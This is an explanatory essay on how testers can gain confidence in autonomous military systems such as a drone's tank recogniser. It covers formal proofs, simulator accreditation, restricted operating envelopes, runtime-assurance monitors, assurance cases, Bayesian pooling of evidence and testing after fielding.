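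Testers can also join an image generator to the network under test. One set of problems in the competition uses a generator that draws a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four other numbers controlling the rest of the scene. A second network then estimates the distance from the picture. The tools have to show that the estimate stays close to the chosen distance for every combination of the five numbers in a small range, and the best tool settled 20 of the 21 cases. Distance is then much like a factor in a designed experiment, and the proof covers every value between two levels. But the proof applies only to pictures that the generator can draw, which were at most 64 pixels wide.

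A detection rate is harder to verify than a property that must always hold. A recogniser that finds 90 per cent of hazy tanks is useful, but a single missed tank disproves the claim that it finds every one. To verify a rate, testers would also need to specify how common each image is. Two of the competition's tools can use samples to give probabilistic guarantees for larger networks, but testers must then sample from the right conditions again.

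### Do any of these methods avoid assumptions about structure?

A correct formal proof holds throughout the region it covers, without assuming that the network's response is smooth or that only a few factors matter. Testers must still assume that the region includes the inputs the sensor will really produce. If an image generator defines the region, they have to assume that it produces every relevant kind of tank and haze.

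Search and surrogates depend on a similar assumption when their data come from a simulator. According to the Department of Defense's guidebook, all the automated search tools it describes need an accredited simulation, one that the responsible officials have approved for that use. It also warns that the usual ways of validating a simulation from a few live tests don't work in regions with no live data, where the system may behave very nonlinearly. Testers most want to search these regions, which lie between the design points.

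Officials who accredit a simulator for those regions are therefore interpolating the difference between simulated and live results. That difference may be small nearly everywhere but jump sharply in a few places. Suppose the recogniser's detection probability falls from 0.90 to 0.30 at 1.85 km in live flights and at 1.90 km in the simulator. The two agree at every range except in that 50 m band, where the simulator is wrong by 0.60. Live flights at 400 m intervals would probably miss the band, so the simulator would appear perfect.

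A search of this simulator would still lead the testers to a drop at 1.90 km, and a few live flights between 1.7 and 2.1 km would show that the real drop comes 50 m sooner. The search would not reveal a drop that occurs only in live flights.

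## What can testers offer when no test programme can cover the conditions?

Testers will leave many conditions untried even after searches and formal proofs. They can then claim less about the system or add other kinds of evidence. Either way, they still have something to test, though it is often not what a classical design would have tested.

### Approving a system for fewer conditions

The simplest way to claim less about a system is to restrict its use. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense recommends task-based certification, in which officials approve a system for a few tasks and add others as evidence accumulates. In *What Counts as Progress in the T&E of Autonomy?*, Tate (2019) gives limits on location and weather as examples of restrictions a system might need.

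Suppose officials approve the drone's recogniser only for clear air, a high sun and open fields. This fixes three of the seven factors and leaves four, which have 2⁴ = 16 combinations. Sixteen passes now cover every combination of the tested levels, so no effects are aliased. The earlier failure at long range, a steep camera angle and high sun would appear in four of the 16 passes. Two of those would have a camouflage net and two would not, so the testers would no longer blame the net.

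Testers would still have to test between the levels, because troops won't fly at exactly 1 km or 3 km. The Department of Defense says on its AI testing web page that comprehensive testing of a large space is feasible only when testers can describe the performance envelope and so interpolate within it. A narrower envelope leaves fewer combinations to test, but gives no new reason to expect performance to vary smoothly inside it.

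Restrictions also reduce how often the commander can use the drone. If each of the three conditions holds 70 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the drone may fly only 34 per cent of the time, and an enemy who learns the limits can attack in haze. Somebody must also be able to check the limits in flight. A clock and a map give the sun's angle, but haze between the drone and a distant target is harder to measure. Testers therefore have to find out whether the crew or the drone detects in time that conditions have moved outside the envelope.

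### The envelope as a probability distribution

Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, proposes that developers specify how often each condition in an envelope occurs, as well as the envelope's limits. His main example is an automatic train that has to detect obstacles. The modeller lists what the train may meet, such as signals, vehicles and weather, and divides each property into classes, such as calm, weak, moderate and strong wind. Each combination of classes is an abstract test case with its own probability. A computer then draws test cases at random according to these probabilities.

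Wiesbrock asks the modeller for the frequency of each class by itself and for formulas that describe how properties depend on one another. An algorithm then works out the probability of every combination, since nobody could fill in a table of them all.

The formulas matter a great deal. Suppose haze is present on 20 per cent of the drone's missions and a low sun on 30 per cent. The two could then coincide on anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent of missions. If the recogniser misses 40 per cent of targets when they coincide and 2 per cent otherwise, its overall miss rate could be anywhere from 2 to 9.6 per cent. Assuming that haze and low sun occur independently gives 4.3 per cent.

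The model also gives testers a rule for when to stop. Let p₀ be the highest acceptable failure rate and p the rate the testers expect, which Wiesbrock sets at half of p₀. The number of random test cases they need is about

n = [z₁√(p(1 − p)) + z₂√(p₀(1 − p₀))]² / (p₀ − p)²

where z₁ and z₂ depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system and accepting a bad one. With both risks at 5 per cent, each z is 1.645, and n is about 3,130 for a limit of one failure in 100 and 31,500 for one in 1,000. The 3/n rule asks for only 300 successes in a row to support the one-in-100 limit, but a system that fails half as often as the limit allows would pass that test only 22 per cent of the time.

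Testers can also use the model's probabilities to reweight old results, if they have results for every class that occurs in service. Wiesbrock wants modellers to keep dividing the classes until the failure rate is likely to be the same throughout each one. He concedes that this can hardly be done systematically with realistic resources, but argues that any approximation is better than none. Variation in the failure rate within a class would do no harm if the test images in that class were a random sample of those in service. In practice, testers photograph the vehicles they can borrow, so the images in the class "tank, hazy, 3 km" may all show the same tank on the same afternoon.

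Sparrow and colleagues object that the field distribution is likely to be unknown, and this objection applies to any such scheme. Wiesbrock's method makes a modeller's assumptions explicit, so that others can check them, but it can't supply missing facts. How much this matters depends on how strong a claim the testers want to make. If the model's probability for every set of situations is wrong by at most d, the failure rate calculated from it is also wrong by at most d, because the failures are themselves a set of situations. A model accurate to within one percentage point can therefore support a claim that the recogniser finds about 90 per cent of tanks, but not a claim of one failure in a million, because the one per cent of probability that the model misplaces might contain nearly all the failures.

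The objection that no test programme can cover the conditions is decisive against claims about very rare failures but fairly weak against claims about average performance on a familiar route. When an enemy chooses the conditions, testers can calculate the failure rate under several plausible distributions of conditions and report the highest, but they still have to anticipate the distribution the enemy will create.

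### A monitor, a switch and a backup

Runtime assurance is meant to limit the consequences when a network is unreliable. The Department of Defense's AI guidebook describes an arrangement in which a network and a less capable but more dependable controller run in parallel, and a monitor selects which output to use for each input. The monitor might check whether the input is unlike the training data, or whether a tiny change to the input would change the network's output. On the drone, the backup controller might make the aircraft climb to a safe height and circle until an operator takes over.

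Suppose the network would fail in 1 per cent of situations. The monitor switches to the backup in 95 per cent of those, and also in 5 per cent of the situations the network would have handled correctly. The backup fails in 2 per cent of the situations it receives.

| Out of 10,000 situations | Number | Switches to backup | Failures with runtime assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network would fail | 100 | 95 | 5 missed by the monitor, 2 by the backup |
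| Network would succeed | 9,900 | 495 | 10 by the backup |

Failures drop from 100 to about 17. But five switches in six are unnecessary, and they cause more than half of the remaining failures. If the backup failed one time in five, there would be about 123 failures, and the drone would do better without the arrangement.

Testers therefore need four rates instead of one: how often the network fails, how often the backup fails, how often the monitor switches unnecessarily and how often it misses a failure. Missed failures are the hardest to measure. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the monitor misses no more than 5 per cent of failures, testers need about 60 situations in which the network would fail, and the monitor must catch every one. If the network fails once in 100 flights, collecting those situations takes about 6,000 flights. A search in a simulator would find failures much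 faster, but a monitor that catches those may still miss a kind of failure that nobody has found. The Department of Defense gives no error rates for monitors in its autonomy guidebook's section on runtime assurance. It describes defining the boundary of safe behaviour and checking it in real time as a significant challenge.

The backup is usually easier to test. If it has few inputs and follows simple rules, a small designed experiment may suit it well. But testers must start their runs from the situations in which the monitor will hand over control, such as a steep dive close to the ground, and check that the backup still has time to recover.

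Switching between controllers can also cause failures that neither would cause alone. Suppose the drone's error consists of its distance y from the planned line and its heading error h, in suitable units. At each step, the network sets the new y to 2h and the new h to 0, while the backup sets the new y to 0 and the new h to 2y. Either one alone removes any error within two steps. But if the monitor alternates between them, starting with the network and with y = 0 and h = 1, the error doubles at each step, from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and 16. Requiring the drone to stay with one controller for at least two steps would fix this. Testing the network and the backup separately would never reveal the problem, so the AI guidebook tells testers to check the switch in both directions and look for harmful interactions.

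Bowers and Thomas described a hazard analysis of an uncrewed aircraft under neural network control, which the Department of Defense summarises in its autonomy guidebook. The aircraft had already been through the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes but had not yet begun flight tests. For each command, the analysts asked what would happen if it came when it shouldn't, failed to come, came at the wrong time or lasted too long. They found 50 further safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes in the test procedures. The aircraft's protection against leaving its flight envelope was inadequate, it was sometimes unclear whether the human or the network was in control, and the manoeuvre for returning control to the human was possibly unsafe. Experts identified these hazards on paper, so the analysis doesn't measure how often a monitor errs in flight. The findings suggest that test teams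 should examine the handover at least as closely as the network.

### Looking inside the system

Testers can't determine why a system succeeded or failed from a test that records only outcomes. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of Tesla cars that drove into stationary fire engines while on Autopilot. The same crash could result from a faulty sensor, a software defect or a deliberate design choice, and each would need a different remedy. The Department of Defense therefore wants developers to build in instruments that log the sensor data, the system's inferences from it and the actions the system evaluated.

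Tate argues that such evidence also bears on untested conditions, because a system that behaves correctly for the right reasons is more likely to do so elsewhere. His example is PilotNet, an NVIDIA network that steers a car from camera images. An analysis of the pixels that most influenced its steering found that it made very little use of the road surface and relied on features that mark the road's edges. This gives testers a reason to try roads with faint or missing edges, a factor they might otherwise have missed, but they still have to run the test.

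Tate and Sparrow (2018), in *Acquisition Challenges of Autonomous Systems*, explain why this kind of instrument is hard to build. They compare a trained network's output to a hunch. Tracing the calculation reveals only weighted sums, so testers first have to work out what the internal patterns mean and how they should look when the system works properly. On a small drone, recording them also takes space and power, which may alter the behaviour under test.

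Tate and Sparrow warn that contractors may also object to the instruments, seeing them as an attempt to obtain intellectual property that the government hasn't bought. The same problem affects training data, which testers need in order to look for missing conditions. In the AI guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that contractual rights to the data can affect test planning, and it recommends that developers supply two summaries. A data card records the data's origin, processing and known limitations, and a model card describes the model's purpose and known weaknesses. Both help testers choose conditions, but they will omit any gap the developers didn't notice, such as a lack of haze in the data.

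In *Digital Engineering Enhanced T&E of Learning-Based Systems*, Freeman and Wach (2023) hypothesize that testers need fewer test samples if they have the model, fewer still with its training data and algorithm, and fewest with the engineering models of the whole system. The government could then weigh the price of the rights to this material against the cost of the tests it saves. Freeman, Wach and their colleagues built two small demonstrations, using a football match and road traffic in place of military scenes, but left measuring any saving to future work.

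Some evidence suggests that training data can at least show where to test. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation for AI/ML, Autonomous, and Evolving Systems* (2024) reports that model performance varied more on test images with combinations of conditions missing from the training data than on images with combinations the data included. This is a good reason to devote more runs to the missing combinations, but not to skip the others, where the earlier digit experiments found most of the errors.

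### From evidence to an argument

An assurance case sets out a claim about the system, the evidence for it and the argument that connects them. In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense tells developers to break the main claim into smaller ones and look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine them. For the drone, the main claim might be that it finds at least 90 per cent of tanks within its approved envelope.

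| Smaller claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The drone stays within its envelope | Trials of its visibility and sun-angle limits | Haze near the target that nobody on board can detect |
| Test conditions match those in service | Weather records and intelligence reports | The enemy changes how it hides its tanks |
| The drone finds 90 per cent of tanks in tests | Flights and simulations | All the images show the same few tanks |
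| The fielded version is the tested one | Software records | An update after the last test |

A classical test report deals mainly with the third row of the table, but each of the other rows also needs its own tests or records. If officials are 95 per cent confident in each of the four claims, their confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80 per cent. Confidence is rarely this easy to quantify in practice, and the Department of Defense lists assessing overall confidence among the method's difficulties.

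Richard and colleagues think the weak point for agentic systems is the argument connecting test results to behaviour in the field. They argue that a test programme can satisfy every procedural requirement and still give little reason to expect the same behaviour in the field. They think testers could still support narrower claims if the methods mature, such as claims about a bounded mission or about how much results vary between runs. For whatever remains uncertain, they want an expiry date on the evidence and a named owner. An expiry date would also be useful for a recogniser with fixed weights, because the enemy and the camera both change.

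### Adding earlier tests to later ones

Bayesian statistics gives testers a way to combine simulations, prototype trials and flights in one estimate. In Freeman and Wach's version, the testers begin with a guess at the success rate, p, and decide how many real tests, N, that guess is worth. They set α = pN and β = N − α. After s successes and f failures in new tests, the estimated success rate is

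(α + s) / (α + β + s + f)

Suppose the recogniser finds the tank in 900 of 1,000 simulated passes and then in 14 of 20 real ones. The testers' estimate of its real detection rate depends mostly on how much they trust the simulation.

| Weight given to the simulation | Estimated success rate | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None (all rates equally likely at first) | 0.68 | 0.10 |
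| Equal to 20 flights | 0.80 | 0.06 |
| Equal to 1,000 flights | 0.90 | 0.01 |

The last row looks the most precise but is the least believable. If the real success rate were 0.90, the drone would succeed in 14 or fewer of 20 flights only about 1 per cent of the time, so the flights are good evidence that the simulator overstates the success rate. The formula doesn't check for this disagreement, so testers have to compare the two sets of results themselves before pooling them. They also have to do this with results from an earlier version of the network, whose successes may be weak evidence of how the retrained one will perform.

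Relevant earlier evidence can reduce the amount of testing needed. According to a presentation in the Institute for Defense Analyses' Test Science Document Library, reliability tests that draw on earlier results and expert judgement can often be smaller. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center tried a related method on a simulated driving system. After each test, software chose the next by weighing its cost against how much it should reduce uncertainty about the system's requirements. The method reached the target after 17 tests, most of them in cheap, crude simulations, at a total cost of 1.61 units, compared with 10 tests and 4.34 units using only the most realistic simulation. However, all of these tests were simulations, and the method requires a figure for how likely each kind of test is to represent real performance, which for a weapon could come only from live trials.

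### Testing after the system enters service

In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense expects future autonomous systems to need testing after fielding, because complete testing beforehand is often impossible and many of the most serious failures are very rare. It recommends continuous monitoring, regular exercises in difficult conditions and teams that try to make the fielded system fail. Hardware changes are one reason to keep testing. Researchers at the Acquisition Innovation Research Center simulated damaged pixels, a dimmer image and changes in camera resolution, and found that these altered a detector's performance.

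Fielding a system in stages limits the harm it can do while testers learn from its use in service. Suppose that a drone's true failure rate is one in 500 missions and officials want no more than one in 1,000. They first allow 300 supervised missions, which the drone has a 55 per cent chance of completing without a failure. If it does, they allow 3,000 more. At least one failure is then almost certain and would alert officials to the problem, but troops should expect about six if nobody stops the trial. Gathering evidence in service therefore adds little to the test budget but may harm people nearby.

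Service records also lack some information that range tests can provide. A drone that misses a hidden tank usually reports nothing, so nobody learns of the failure unless another source finds the tank. Peacetime missions reveal little about how the network would perform against an enemy trying to deceive it. Testers still need planned trials with known targets, even after thousands of uneventful missions.

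### Is this a weaker standard of proof?

Tate and Sparrow warn that unless the Pentagon changes how it develops and tests autonomous systems, it will either not field them or have "very little reason to believe" that they are safe and effective. Most of the proposals above can worsen this problem if officials treat them as substitutes for tests. An assurance case can make thin evidence look orderly, and officials can use a promise to test after fielding to justify a short test programme beforehand.

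Tate and Sparrow also give the usual reply, that the armed forces have always asked for reasonable confidence rather than proof. Nobody proves, for example, that an infantryman will never shoot a civilian. Sparrow and colleagues point out that aviation and medical device regulators have procedures for establishing safety where exhaustive testing is impossible, and that armed forces have such procedures for explosives.

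The reply is right about exhaustive proof, but in the older cases people had other grounds for confidence. An engineer can calculate a bridge's load before anyone builds it, as Tate and Sparrow note, but no comparable theory predicts what an autonomous system will do. The comparison with soldiers has a similar weakness. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2019), in *Operational Testing of Systems with Autonomy*, observe that anyone who has reached 18 has had years of field testing. Testers can trust a recruit who walks on asphalt to walk on sand and snow, but they need evidence that a machine can.

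Tate and Sparrow call a system dependable only to the extent that testers have tried as hard as possible to show that it isn't, and failed. This standard is demanding if testers have the time, access and authority to keep looking. It also makes the length and scope of a test programme impossible to predict, so a programme manager with a fixed budget and delivery date has a strong reason to stop early.
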